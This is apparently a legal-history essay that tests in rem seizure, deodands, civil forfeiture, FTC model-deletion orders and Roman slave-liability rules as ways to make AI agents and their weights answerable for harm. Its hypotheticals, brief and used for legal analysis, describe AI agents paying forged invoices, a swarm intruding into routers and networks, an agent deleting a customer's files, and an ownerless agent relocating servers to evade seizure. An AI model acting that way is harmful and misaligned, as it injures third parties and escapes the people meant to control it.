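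In *Harrods Limited v. Sixty Internet Domain Names* (4th Cir. 2002), the London department store sued sixty names that a former affiliate in Buenos Aires had registered in Virginia. Each name was a separate defendant, including close variants such as harrodsbank.com, harrodsbank.net and harrodsbank.org. The trial court ordered the transfer of 54 names, and the Fourth Circuit upheld that order and sent the dispute over the other six back for further proceedings. The affiliate had registered about 300 such names, so the suit left some 240 untouched. The store also could not win damages in rem, because the statute offers only forfeiture, cancellation or transfer of the name.

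A claimant also has to sue in the right place. In *Mattel, Inc. v. Barbie-club.com* (2002), Mattel sued 57 domain names in New York and had their registration certificates sent to the court there, though only four of the names were with a New York registrar. The Second Circuit held that Mattel had to sue where the registrar or registry was, and that depositing papers in New York did not give the court power over the other names. A victim who downloads a model's weights and gives them to a judge would presumably have the same problem, because holding a copy would not give the court control over the agent.

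A court can get around an uncooperative intermediary if it has power over the central register. Revision Legal's *Cybersquatting Enforcement and in Rem Proceedings* describes a dispute over aol.org in which a foreign registrar refused to hand over the name, so the court ordered the American registry for all .org names to transfer it. The judge added that the foreign registrants might have avoided American jurisdiction by choosing an ending such as .kr, which has a foreign registry.

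None of these cases involved AI, but the registered title that Leibo and colleagues propose would resemble a domain name in the ways that mattered to the judges. A court could take the title with one order to the registrar, without finding the agent's servers. The order would reach only the titles it named, and it might not reach an agent registered abroad.

The victim might also receive nothing, since a title is worth money only if somebody else can use it. Leibo and colleagues suggest making digital identities non-transferable, which would prevent a sanctioned agent from buying a clean one. But a court can't auction a title that nobody may transfer. Seizing it would end the agent's registered business without compensating the victim, unless the registrar held a deposit that could be used for that. Leibo and colleagues mention such deposits as a possible condition of registration.

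An agent does not need permission to trade in order to break into routers, so in the swarm case a register would be more useful as evidence than as something to seize. Blycha and colleagues design their register so that a subagent's entry can be traced to a legal person who is liable for the loss, even after the subagent has stopped running. The victim could then sue that person.

### Orders that cover more than one copy

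Most in rem judgments affect only the objects in the court's custody, even if identical ones exist elsewhere. Alexander and colleagues mention a 1941 suit against 11¼ dozen packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". A judgment against those 135 packages would not condemn the same powders in another city.

Title 21 of the U.S. Code (Food and Drugs) lets the government seize mislabelled products, following admiralty procedure as closely as possible. The government may normally bring only one seizure suit over the same labelling fault, unless it has already won a case about that fault or officials have good reason to believe that the product is dangerous or that its label is fraudulent or seriously misleading. When there are several suits, the seller can ask a court to combine them into one trial. A court can order the goods destroyed or sold, but the proceeds of a sale go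 to the Treasury rather than to customers.

*Ewing v Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) concerned eleven suits that officials brought in four months to seize Nutrilite, a food supplement. The alleged fault was in a sales booklet suggesting that Nutrilite relieved diabetes and other illnesses; nobody claimed that the supplement itself was harmful. The company cut the offending pages and later added new ones, and officials made a new finding about each version before recommending more seizures. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the seizures without prior hearings because the company could defend itself in the suits that followed. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, citing the trial court's findings that the government had meant to harass the company.

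If a legislature applied the same rules to AI, a regulator that had won one case about a faulty model could seize further copies wherever it found them, but it would need a new finding to seize a fork. Officials assessed three versions of the Nutrilite booklet in about ten weeks, whereas someone with a public model can produce three forks in a day. The drug statute also lets the government seize the plates and dies used to make counterfeit drugs. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the file from which its operator starts new instances, but a file is much easier to duplicate than a die.

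Massachusetts once had a procedure that affected every copy of a book without seizing any of them. In *Memoirs v Massachusetts* (1966), the state's attorney general had sued John Cleland's eighteenth-century novel *Fanny Hill* by name. The court gave notice in a Boston newspaper and by registered mail to the publisher, which defended the book in court. The trial judge declared the book obscene but ordered no one to hand over a copy. But under the statute, anyone who later sold an obscene book covered by such a decree was conclusively presumed to know that it was obscene, and could go to prison for up to five years. Justice William Brennan noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion that the decree was likely to suppress the book throughout the state.

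The Supreme Court reversed the decree. Brennan reasoned that the state court had found some literary value in the book, and that a book with any social value was not obscene. Because the book itself was on trial, the judges also had to consider all its possible uses, and the risk that some sellers would exploit it did not justify banning it for others. If a legislature ever allowed a trial of a model's weights, the court would also have to weigh all their uses, even in a case that began with one forged invoice. People may use the same weights to book freight, write birthday cards and probe networks.

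A decree like the Massachusetts one could still help against identical copies of a faulty model. A court could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file, and declare that anyone who runs the unrepaired model after a certain date will be treated as knowing of the fault. Nobody would have to find the copies first, and deployers who acquired the model in good faith would get a warning before they owed anything.

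Such a decree would not cover forks, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A New York judge faced a similar problem with a series of obscene booklets in the case that became *Kingsley Books v Brown* (1957). The judge ordered the destruction of the booklets in evidence but refused to ban later issues that the court had not seen.

### Whether seizure could reach forks

Sister-ship arrest lets a claimant seize another ship belonging to the same owner. Leibo and colleagues do not discuss it, so applying it to AI agents extends their comparison. The rule would reach a fork only if the fork and the original had the same owner, because it depends on ownership rather than descent. If a company's bookkeeping agent caused a loss, the victim could seize the wallet of the same company's sales agent, even if the two ran on unrelated weights. The victim could also reach a fork that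 the company ran under another name, but not a stranger's fork or a copy that a friend ran after the company closed. Operators could avoid the rule by putting each agent in its own company, as shipowners do with ships, unless courts looked at who controlled the companies.

A rule based on descent would let a victim seize the assets of any agent with the same weights, including agents whose owners had no connection to the harm. *The Bold Buccleugh* offers some support for this rule, because the lien in that case bound a buyer who had done nothing wrong. But that buyer acquired the same ship that had been in the collision, and did so afterward, when he could have asked about past accidents. Suppose a student downloads a public model in January, and a stranger's copy of the same file causes a $1 million loss in March. The student's copy had no part in the harm, and no inquiry in January could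 have revealed the claim. The victim could still seize the assets of the student's agent as readily as those of the stranger's.

Legislators could choose a narrower rule that covers only copies made from the harmful agent after the harm, and any money or customer accounts transferred with them. Similarly, under fraudulent transfer law, a creditor can usually recover property that a debtor gave away to avoid paying, but not from somebody who bought it in good faith at a fair price. The narrower rule would apply to the friend who took over the closed business for nothing. What the victim recovered would be mainly the money and accounts, because public weights have almost no resale value.

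Leibo and colleagues come closest to covering forks in one version of their registration scheme, which treats an agent as part of a network of relationships. Registration would involve checking which agent created which. After a harm, later agents in the same line could face closer scrutiny, and a new agent might need a supervisor and an organisation willing to share the risk of a collective penalty. This would spare innocent holders from seizure but still burden them for conduct they had no part in. It also requires an accurate record of which agent came from which, and outsiders did not at first have one for Cursor's Composer 2.

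Innocent holders have a weaker objection to seizure when its purpose is to prevent harm rather than to compensate a victim. The government can seize a mislabelled drug even from a pharmacist who has done nothing wrong. Under the U.S. Code, a court can return condemned goods to an owner who pays the costs and posts a bond, so that the owner can fix the defect under official supervision. A court that found a defect shared by every copy of a model's published weights could likewise let deployers keep the model if they retrained it or added a check on payments. Each careful firm would then pay for a repair, whereas a lien for the victim's $1 million loss could make one of them pay the full amount.

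## The deodand: forfeiting the object that caused a death

English officials once confiscated horses, carts and ships that had killed someone, even when the owners had done nothing wrong. Lawyers called such an object a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". Deodands appear regularly in coroners' records from the thirteenth century, and Parliament abolished them in 1846. Applying the rule required deciding how much of a cart, a mill or a train counted as the object that caused the death, and the same question arises with software.

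### How an inquest made an object forfeit

After a sudden death, a coroner summoned a jury from the neighbouring towns to view the body and establish the cause. If the jurors found that an animal or a movable object had caused the death, they named it and valued it. The object or its value then went to the Crown, which was supposed to spend the money on alms. In many places the Crown had granted the right to collect the forfeit to a lord of the manor, a bishop or a town. Owners often paid the value and kept the object, although Kirton-Darling notes in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* that the sources disagree about whether they had a legal right to choose.

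An owner could forfeit an object without being at fault. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that if one man kills another with a third man's sword, the third man loses the sword. He described the deodand as arising from "the misfortune rather than the crime of the owner", though he thought an owner whose cart ran somebody over had probably been careless. Roman noxal surrender allowed an owner to hand the offending slave or animal to the victim, but the family of someone killed by a deodand had no right to anything.

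### The wheel or the whole cart

Blackstone gave a rule for how much of an object was forfeit. If a man climbs the wheel of a stationary cart, falls off and dies, the owner loses only the wheel. If the cart is moving and the wheel runs over him, the owner also loses the cart and its load, because their weight on the wheel made the injury worse.

Medieval juries often forfeited only part of the object. Butler (2020), in *Carts, Ships, and Trains*, describes a case in which a cart ran over a child and the jurors found that only the wheels had been moving, so the owner kept the rest. In 1377 a mill in Buckinghamshire killed William Wanter. The jury forfeited one moving part, worth three shillings, and the miller kept his livelihood. In 1336 a drunken sailor slipped while climbing down a rope from a ship's mast. The jury found that only the rope had moved and valued it at ten shillings, more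 than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether the jurors were punishing the shipmaster for poor supervision.

Other officials took everything they could. In 1281 the king gave a London friary a forfeited cart with its four horses and load of wool and cheese. According to research by Anna Pervukhin that Kirton-Darling cites, juries created the practice case by case, and legal writers later tried to find rules in it. Blackstone's account is therefore tidier than what happened at inquests.

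The rule for moving carts is still a usable test for a swarm. In the home-network case, it would cover every agent that was running at the time and contributed to the intrusion, whichever company's model the agent used. It would include the Qwen agents that probed the routers but not an idle agent on the same computer. Investigators with good logs could apply this test without working out any agent's goals, a step that Arbel and colleagues' approach requires.

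The test is harder to apply to the weights. An instance cannot run without them, just as a cart cannot move without wheels, but thousands of other instances may be running on the same weights. Those instances did not contribute to the harm, even if they share the fault that caused it. A medieval jury faced with a badly designed cart forfeited only that cart, not the others the same wheelwright had built.

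### Juries against the railways

A train was harder to divide than a cart, because the engine and all its carriages move together. The historian Smith thinks the rule on motion left juries little choice but to forfeit whole trains at high values. Kirton-Darling disagrees, because juries could still forfeit only one part or set a low value. In 1833, after a train of sand wagons killed a girl, Jane Hazell, a jury set a deodand of £2 on a single wagon and its sand. The large sums that followed were therefore at least partly deliberate. The *Monthly Law Magazine* reported in 1841 that deodands had risen during the previous year to £500, £800 and finally £2,000.

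Some juries said openly that the amount of the deodand expressed disapproval. The Spectator reported an 1840 inquest on a man fatally injured while steering a steam-carriage through London. The jurors set a deodand of £10 on the vehicle to show that they "disapproved, as dangerous" of such carriages on common roads.

On 24 December 1841 a Great Western Railway goods train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. Three carriages of third-class passengers were travelling between the engine and the heavy goods wagons, and the wagons crushed them. Eight people died at the scene and a ninth died in hospital. The first inquest jury found the deaths accidental but set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. It blamed the company for putting passengers so close to the engine and for failing to keep a proper watch on the cutting. The company's engineer, Isambard Kingdom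 Brunel, testified that passengers were safer near the engine than at the back, where another train might run into them. A second jury added £100 for the ninth death.

The £1,100 was due to Robert Palmer, the local lord of the manor. After *The Times* reported that the families would each get £100, some of them petitioned him, and he had to explain that he might never receive the money. He never did, because the courts overturned both deodands.

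The Court of Queen's Bench, which reviewed inquests, struck down several large deodands in the early 1840s, usually on technical grounds. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and radical member of Parliament, told the Commons about a £2,000 deodand against a railway company that had kept an employee despite serious misconduct, after which the employee caused a fatal accident. The court struck down that deodand too, although the Attorney General and another leading lawyer had told Wakley they thought the verdict would survive.

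In 1846 Lord Campbell brought two bills to the House of Lords together. One abolished deodands. The other became the *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, which opens by stating that nobody could then sue a person who had wrongfully caused another's death. Campbell called this discreditable. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, he pointed out that a passenger whose leg was broken through a railway's negligence could claim damages, while the family of a passenger killed by worse negligence could not. Hansard also records his prediction that juries under the new law would award families enough to teach careless railway companies a lesson. Both bills became law that August.

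### What deodands did for safety and for victims

There is little evidence that deodands made railways safer. Campbell told the Lords that Wakley, an experienced coroner, had found "no benefit whatever" in them. The historian Elisabeth Cawthon has found coroners and juries who used the threat of a deodand to bargain for safer working practices, but Kirton-Darling accepts that this was uncommon. Companies also had less reason to fear a deodand if they expected the Queen's Bench to cancel it.

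Medieval shipowners complained that forfeitures had a different effect, discouraging people from building ships. The Commons told the king this in 1377 and 1381, and in 1399 they told him that a shortage of flat-bottomed boats was making food more expensive in London. Butler reports that the king preferred to keep his right to forfeitures and waive it for owners who pleaded with him. The petitioners wanted relief and may have exaggerated, but their complaint makes sense. If owners lose a ship however carefully the crew behaves, they can avoid the risk only by owning fewer ships.

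Some families did get money. According to Kirton-Darling, one London widow in 1825 received £50 for the coach and horses that had run over her husband, and another received £10 for the cask of ginger her husband had been carrying when he fell down a hole. In 1833 a jury apparently persuaded a shipowner to support a dead man's widow by threatening a deodand. Smith thought the practice was developing into a system of compensation, "although at a painfully slow rate".

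The 1846 Act gave families a claim based on their loss rather than the train's value. But they had to prove negligence and financial loss in a court that many of them could not afford. Kirton-Darling regards the change as a loss for poor families and for local juries, who could no longer hold a company to account. Cawthon's book, *Job Accidents and the Law in England's Early Railway Age*, attributes the law's strictness towards injured workers partly to lawmakers' anger at medically trained coroners, especially Wakley. Donal Nolan, a legal scholar at Oxford, defends the Act as a "pragmatic and rational response" to wrongful death, in an abstract quoted in Legal History Blog's *Nolan on the Fatal Accidents Act* (2017). His case is stronger on the principle than on access to the courts, because the deodand made payment depend on whether a locomotive or a handcart killed the father, which makes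 no difference to the family's loss.

### Civil forfeiture

American courts did not adopt the deodand, but American statutes let the government confiscate property used in a crime. Judges have cited the deodand as an ancestor of these laws. Three Supreme Court decisions in the 1990s set out how far this confiscation can go.

In *Austin v United States* (1993), the government sought to take Richard Austin's mobile home and car repair shop because he had fetched two grams of cocaine from the home and sold them at the shop. The Court held that forfeiture under the drug statutes was partly a punishment, so the constitutional ban on excessive fines applied to it. In *United States v Bajakajian* (1998), the Court explained that a forfeiture is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence. Without such a limit, the penalty depends on what the offender happened to use, so a dealer who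 sold the same two grams from a rented room would not have lost a building.

In *Bennis v Michigan* (1996), police caught a man with a prostitute in a Pontiac that he and his wife had bought for $600, and a state court ordered the car forfeited. His wife, Tina Bennis, had known nothing about his conduct and asked for her half of the car's value. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution did not entitle her to it, relying partly on old cases about ships, including *The Malek Adhel*. In 2000, Congress responded to wider criticism of forfeiture by creating a defence for innocent owners in most federal civil forfeiture cases. It protects owners who did not know of the illegal use, or who did what they reasonably could to stop it once they found out.

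A government that confiscated a $100 million model over one forged invoice would probably face a challenge under *Austin*. A deployer who had downloaded a copy of the weights and used it carefully would have to rely mainly on a statutory defence, because innocent owners have little constitutional protection under *Bennis*.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy AI models, mostly over how the companies obtained their training data. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models as well as the data. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for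 AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took the decision as a sign that regulators were willing to have a flawed model scrapped entirely.

The technology blog Pixel Envy wondered how anyone could remove some people's photographs from a model trained on everybody's. The order avoided this problem by covering any model that Everalbum had developed even partly with its app users' biometric data. The company had to delete the whole model, much as the owner of a moving cart forfeited the load along with the wheel.

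Wilson (2024), in *Governing “Things”*, places these orders in a long history of attempts to govern animals and objects, alongside the French trial of a pig hanged in 1494 for killing a baby. The comparison is misleading because the orders were meant to take a benefit away from a company, and the FTC's case did not depend on anything the model had done. Even the deodand was less like a trial than the pig's case. As Kirton-Darling points out, nobody charged the cart or the horse with anything, and the jury considered the object only as part of its account of how someone had died.

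The Everalbum definition would cover many forks. If the company had retrained a forbidden model and renamed it, the new version would still have come partly from the users' data, however much computing went into the retraining, so the definition doesn't need to specify how much change makes a new model. It is less clear whether the definition would cover a student model trained only on the forbidden model's outputs.

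The main limit of an FTC deletion order is that it binds only the company it names. A stranger who already has a copy of the model has not agreed to delete it. The FTC tried to reduce this gap in its 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. That works when the company knows who has the copies, but a developer that has published its model's weights usually cannot list everyone who downloaded them.

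A definition based on descent suits the FTC's purpose better than it would suit a rule about harm. Every model built on wrongly obtained data benefits from that data. But a fork of a harmful model may not be harmful, because its maker may have trained the fault away. Deleting every descendant of the model in the forged-invoice case would destroy the repaired forks along with the faulty ones.

The FTC may also be moving away from this remedy. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce false product reviews (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). That order had banned a service and did not require Rytr to delete a model. But according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the decision was the agency's first under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which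 directed it to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms is among the measures "viewed as the more extreme". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, conclude that the remedy could fall out of use. Neither development cancels the existing deletion orders.

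### Forfeiting one copy or every copy

If a legislature revived the deodand for AI agents and extended it from deaths to financial losses, a jury in the common-model case could forfeit the instance that paid the forged invoice. The Great Western would have needed a new locomotive after a forfeiture, but the firm would start another instance from the same file within minutes, at almost no cost.

A jury could raise the penalty by valuing the instance at far more than it was worth, as the jurors of 1336 may have done with the rope. The figure would then be a fine presented as a valuation, and judges would ask what it was based on, as the Queen's Bench did with the railway verdicts. A legislature that wants a larger payment can tie it openly to the victim's loss or the defendant's carelessness, roughly as Parliament did in 1846.

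Forfeiting the weights everywhere would make the penalty large but mostly unrelated to the harm. If the developer keeps the weights secret and spent $100 million on training them, the penalty would rise from a few cents to $100 million, whether the client lost $5,000 or $5 million. The client would get none of it unless the statute provided for that. As with an arrest of the weights, the other 1,999 firms would lose their agents too. The merchants aboard the *Fredeland*, a German trading ship, were in a similar position. Butler describes how some men floating carelessly past in a boat one night struck the ship's anchor cable off Great Yarmouth and drowned. Officials seized the ship and everything in it, though nobody aboard had known of the accident, and the merchants had to go to Parliament to get it released.

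If the weights are public, forfeiture would mostly burden careful deployers, who would delete their copies when a court ordered it, while careless or hostile operators kept theirs. A defence for innocent owners would spare the careful firms but leave thousands of copies running with the same fault. Forfeiting every copy is therefore easiest to justify when the fault is dangerous and nobody can repair it. If repair is possible, supervised repair of the kind American drug law allows would burden careful deployers much less.

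The deodand could suit ownerless agents because a jury could declare an object forfeit without knowing who owned it. Collecting the object could be harder. In 1367 a ship overturned in a storm and a passenger drowned, and the owner apparently fled with the ship before the jury had finished. An agent that can move itself to another server could evade seizure more quickly.

The agent's wallet would be worth more than its software, but a jury could take the money in it only if that money had helped cause the harm. In 1313 a servant named Simon Basil drowned in a river with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt. The local bailiffs declared the money a deodand, and the Bishop of Ely kept it until the king intervened. Butler considers the claim a pretext, since the coins did not make Basil lose his footing. But £50 in silver pennies weighed about 17 kilograms, which could have kept him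 from swimming. An ownerless agent's money pays for the servers it runs on, so a jury could reasonably find that the money contributed to the harm. But under the old rule the money would go to the Crown, and the victim would have to ask the Crown for a share.

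## Roman law on harm and debts caused by slaves

Roman law gave the victim a claim against the owner of a slave who did harm, unlike the English law of deodands. It also made owners liable for many of their slaves' business debts. These rules interest writers on AI because Roman slaves were property, yet they ran shops, captained ships and bargained with strangers.

### Property that could bargain

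As Rome came to dominate the Mediterranean, the number of slaves rose sharply, and heads of households left more of their business to them. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) explains that merchants hesitated to deal with slaves because, under the old law, a contract bound only the people who made it. A merchant who sold grain on credit to a slave could not sue the slave, who was not a legal person, or the owner, who had promised nothing. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of lawsuits, responded over time with six kinds of claim against the owner.

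Like a slave's owner, the deployer of an AI agent profits from decisions it can't fully predict and doesn't want to check one by one. Andrew Katz drew the comparison in 2008, in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*. He saw the Roman rules as a balance between protecting owners from an errant slave's debts and assuring other traders that they could safely deal with slaves.

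Some lawyers dislike borrowing from the law of slavery because slavery was an atrocity. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, observes that proposals to apply it to AI draw on "the darker history of slavery" rather than on the history of excluded people winning recognition as persons. Chesterman also warns that equating AI with oppressed humans could trivialise the achievement of human rights and obscure the difference between feeling something and simulating it.

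Heine and Quintavalla reply that they borrow only the way Roman law divided risk between an owner and the people who dealt with the slave, and do not offer Roman law as a blueprint. They stress that slaves, unlike AI systems, were human beings who could think and feel. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, instead aims to show how limited the modern division between persons and things is compared with the Roman one. The rules also covered more than slavery, which helps the case for borrowing from them. Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook from the second century AD, describes the same claims against fathers for the acts of sons under their authority, who were free citizens.

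These replies are weaker if future AI systems turn out to have interests of their own. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes the AI pioneer Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 set the cruelty of slavery aside because he did not expect people to feel responsible for a machine's welfare. He worried that a more intelligent slave insists more on doing things his own way. Alexander and colleagues warn that treating future AI systems as objects could affect the absolute prohibition of slavery, and add that the status of slaves always remained vague. *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso, 2018) gives an example of this from the rules on sale and agency, which treated slaves sometimes as objects and sometimes as individuals.

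### Paying for the harm or handing over the slave

When a slave stole or damaged something, the victim could bring a noxal action against the owner. The owner then chose between paying the damages and giving the slave to the victim (noxal surrender). Gaius thought it unjust for a slave's misdeed to cost the owner more than the slave was worth. The owner of a slave worth 5,000 sesterces would normally pay for 3,000 sesterces of damage, but would surrender the slave if the damage came to 20,000, and so lose only 5,000.

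An owner who knew of the wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full. The jurists, whose opinions shaped Roman law, applied this exception narrowly. One gave the example of an owner who sees his slave doing damage across a river but cannot stop it. That owner could still surrender the slave instead of paying. By the same test, a deployer that watched an agent delete a customer's files and could have stopped it but did not would owe the full loss. A deployer that learned of the deletion from the logs the next morning could hand over the agent instead.

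Liability for a wrong followed the slave who committed it. If the owner sold the slave, the victim sued the buyer, and if the owner freed the slave, the victim sued the former slave. The rule resembles the maritime lien, which stays with a ship after a sale. An owner who got rid of a slave to defeat the claim remained liable and could no longer surrender the slave instead of paying damages.

A Roman owner who used noxal surrender, handing over a slave instead of paying damages, lost that slave's work for good. The deployer of an AI agent would lose little by surrendering a single instance, because it could run another copy, so it would choose surrender even if the damages were only $100. But a developer that had to surrender every copy of its secret weights would pay almost any claim to keep them.

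When several people sued over harm done by the same slave, the first to win a judgment received him, and the owner owed the others nothing. The operator of an AI agent could give every victim a copy of the agent, but if the model is public, the copies would have almost no resale value.

Noxal surrender would still soften a rule that made liability follow every copy of a model's weights, including forks. A student who had downloaded the same public file as a stranger whose copy caused harm could delete or hand over their own copy, losing only the work they had put into it. This would protect innocent holders much better than full liability would, but the victim would receive nothing of value.

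The noxal action also required a wrong by the slave, which creates the same difficulty for software as vicarious liability does. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that a modern rule could refer to "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour" instead. And the owner owed nothing if the slave died before the case formally began. The subagents of a finished swarm have usually stopped running by then, so a modern version would have to let the victim claim against the agent that started them.

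### Ten thieves from one household

Theft by several slaves could ruin their owner, because each thief owed a separate penalty. The penalty was twice the value of the stolen goods if nobody had caught the thief in the act. The victim could also recover the value of the goods themselves, but only once. A praetor's edict allowed an owner who had known nothing of the theft to either surrender all the slaves who had taken part or pay what one free thief would have paid. The edict survives in title 47.6 of the Digest, a collection of earlier jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533.

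Suppose ten slaves from one household steal silver worth 1,000 sesterces and spend the proceeds, and each slave is worth 1,500.

| Owner's choice | Calculation | Cost in sesterces |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for each slave separately | Ten penalties of 2,000, plus 1,000 for the silver | 21,000 |
| Surrender all ten slaves | Ten slaves at 1,500 each | 15,000 |
| Pay as one free thief would | One penalty of 2,000, plus 1,000 for the silver | 3,000 |

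The owner will pay 3,000, three times the value of the silver. The victim receives no more than if one person had stolen it instead of ten.

An owner who knew of the theft and could have prevented it did not have this option. The thieves also had to belong to the same household when they stole, so someone who later bought ten thieves from ten different owners could not use the edict. The jurists thought it fair to apply the same rule when several slaves caused damage by carelessness.

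A court that applied this rule to AI agents would count owners instead of agents. In the swarm case, it would not have to decide whether the householder's eighteen Claude instances were one agent or eighteen. The fifteen Qwen agents would belong to the same household because they also worked for the householder, even though another company made their model. The operator of the OpenAI-based service would be liable separately.

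The rule matters mainly for penalties, because compensation for a single loss does not grow with the number of agents that caused it. In California's suit against OpenAI, the edict's principle would favour one penalty for the whole attack over one for each agent, unless OpenAI knew of the attack and could have stopped it. California alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, but a Roman owner lost the edict's protection only if he knew of the theft itself.

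In the common-model case, the edict would group at most the five instances at one firm, and only if they took part in the same wrong. If each paid a different forged invoice, the firm would owe compensation for all five losses.

### The peculium and the debts it covered

Slaves often managed a fund called a peculium. The jurist Tubero defined it as what a slave held separately from the owner's accounts, with the owner's permission, minus anything the slave owed the owner (*The Digest or Pandects*, trans. Scott, 1932). A peculium could include money, land, unpaid debts and even other slaves. It still belonged to the owner, who could add to it, reduce it or take it back.

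According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the owner's liability for a slave's contracts varied with how far the owner had authorised them. The table shows the main rules.

| What the owner had done | What the slave's creditor could claim |
|---|---|
| Ordered the particular contract | The whole debt |
| Put the slave in charge of a ship or a shop | The whole debt, if it came from that business |
| Knew that the slave was trading with the peculium | A proportionate share of the trading stock and profits |
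| Gained from the contract without having approved it | The amount of the gain |
| Allowed the slave a peculium and nothing more | The debt, up to the value of the fund |

Gaius gives an example in which a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius, uses half to pay one of the owner's creditors, and spends the rest on something else. The owner owes all of the 5,000 that went to the creditor, because he gained from it. He is liable for the other 5,000 only up to the value of the peculium. If the peculium holds 2,000, Titius recovers 7,000.

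Any money the slave owed the owner normally came out of the fund first. For instance, a slave might have trading stock worth 6,000 sesterces and no other property, and owe 4,000 to the owner and 8,000 to suppliers. The suppliers could then claim only 2,000. But if the owner had known about the trade, the suppliers could insist that the owner share the stock with them in proportion to what each was owed. The stock would cover half of the total debt of 12,000, so the suppliers would receive 4,000 and the owner 2,000.

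Other rules stopped owners from abusing the arrangement. If an owner emptied the peculium to cheat creditors, a court counted the missing property as if it were still there. An owner also could not avoid the claim by forbidding people to deal with the slave. A similar rule for AI agents would prevent a deployer from escaping liability by stating on its website that the agent's promises do not count.

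### Slaves who managed other slaves

A slave's peculium, or fund, could include under-slaves who had funds of their own. Suppose a slave runs a shop with a fund of 10,000 sesterces, and an under-slave manages 3,000 of it. According to the jurists in Scott's translation, the under-slave's fund was part of the shopkeeper's, so the shopkeeper's creditors could claim up to 10,000. If the under-slave owed money to the owner, that debt reduced only the under-slave's 3,000.

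The arrangement resembles an agent giving each of its subagents part of its budget. Blycha and colleagues use "collection" to mean an agent and all the agents acting under authority derived from it. They note that an agent can also delegate work to an existing agent, in which case liability may depend on whether anyone authorised the delegation. A Roman under-slave had the same owner as the slave in charge, but an outside service that an AI agent consults has its own operator, so its money would not be part of the agent's fund.

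Roman law also had a rule for harm by under-slaves. If a slave captained a ship and an under-slave in the crew damaged something, the owner could surrender the under-slave as part of the captain's peculium. But if the captain had ordered or knowingly allowed the damage, the owner had to pay or surrender the captain. Under this rule, the householder in the swarm case could not settle the victim's claim by surrendering a few Qwen agents that had already finished the work the Claude agent gave them.

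### Proposals for a digital peculium

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that ordering such a person to pay would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing. Ugo Pagallo has proposed a digital peculium. He was concerned that a trading robot could ruin its user, and that strict liability would discourage people from using such robots at all. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* takes up the idea because electronic personhood seems premature given current technology.

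Under such a scheme, a deployer might set aside $50,000 for a purchasing agent and publish the figure, so suppliers would know in advance that they could collect no more than that. Heine and Quintavalla find it sensible to give an AI system specified autonomy up to a liability limit fixed in advance. For harm outside contracts, they would allow insurance alongside the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the fund could be money in escrow, registered capital or insurance. Chesterman would require financial security for potential harm, traceable code and strict duties of oversight, without creating a new legal person.

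A proposal that copied only the claim capped at the peculium would leave out much of the Roman law. A firm that puts an agent in charge of its invoices is much like an owner who appointed a slave to run a shop, and who owed all the shop's debts. Modern contract law also binds a company to deals that its software makes. A digital peculium would therefore reduce what deployers owe in cases where both Roman law and current law make them pay in full.

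Heine and Quintavalla recognise this problem and recommend combining several remedies. Historians disagree about whether the praetors introduced the capped claims before or after the uncapped ones. Heine and Quintavalla conclude from this debate that the first step is to choose which interests to favour. A cap lets owners experiment without fear of bankruptcy, whereas full liability protects the people who deal with them.

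A cap is easier to justify for contracts than for accidents. A supplier can check the fund and ask for payment in advance, but the client who lost money to the forged invoice never dealt with the agent, and neither did the defence contractor whose network the swarm entered. The Roman claim on the peculium was mainly for contracts. When something fell from a room that a son had rented and hit a passer-by, the jurists refused a claim against the father on the son's peculium because there was no contract. A digital peculium that also covered accidents would need a minimum size or compulsory insurance. Otherwise, a deployer could limit its liability to $10 by putting only that much in the fund.

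### Copying an agent that has a fund

Suppose an agent with $30,000 in its fund owes its suppliers $30,000. Its operator then copies it, including its memory, and the copy takes on $60,000 of new debt. Copying the agent does not copy its money, so the law would have to decide what happens to the fund.

If the two agents share the fund, $30,000 has to cover debts of $90,000. If all the creditors are paid in proportion to their claims, the original suppliers receive $10,000, although they never dealt with the copy. If the operator splits the fund equally, the original suppliers can collect $15,000, unless the law also lets them claim against the copy's half. If the copy starts with nothing, the original suppliers can collect the full $30,000, but people who deal with the copy have to check whether anyone has given it money.

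The last rule is the fairest to existing creditors, and it fits the engineering proposal that copying an agent's memory should not copy its authority. It would need the Roman protection against emptying a fund. If the operator moved $20,000 from the original agent to the copy, a court would treat the money as still available to the original suppliers.

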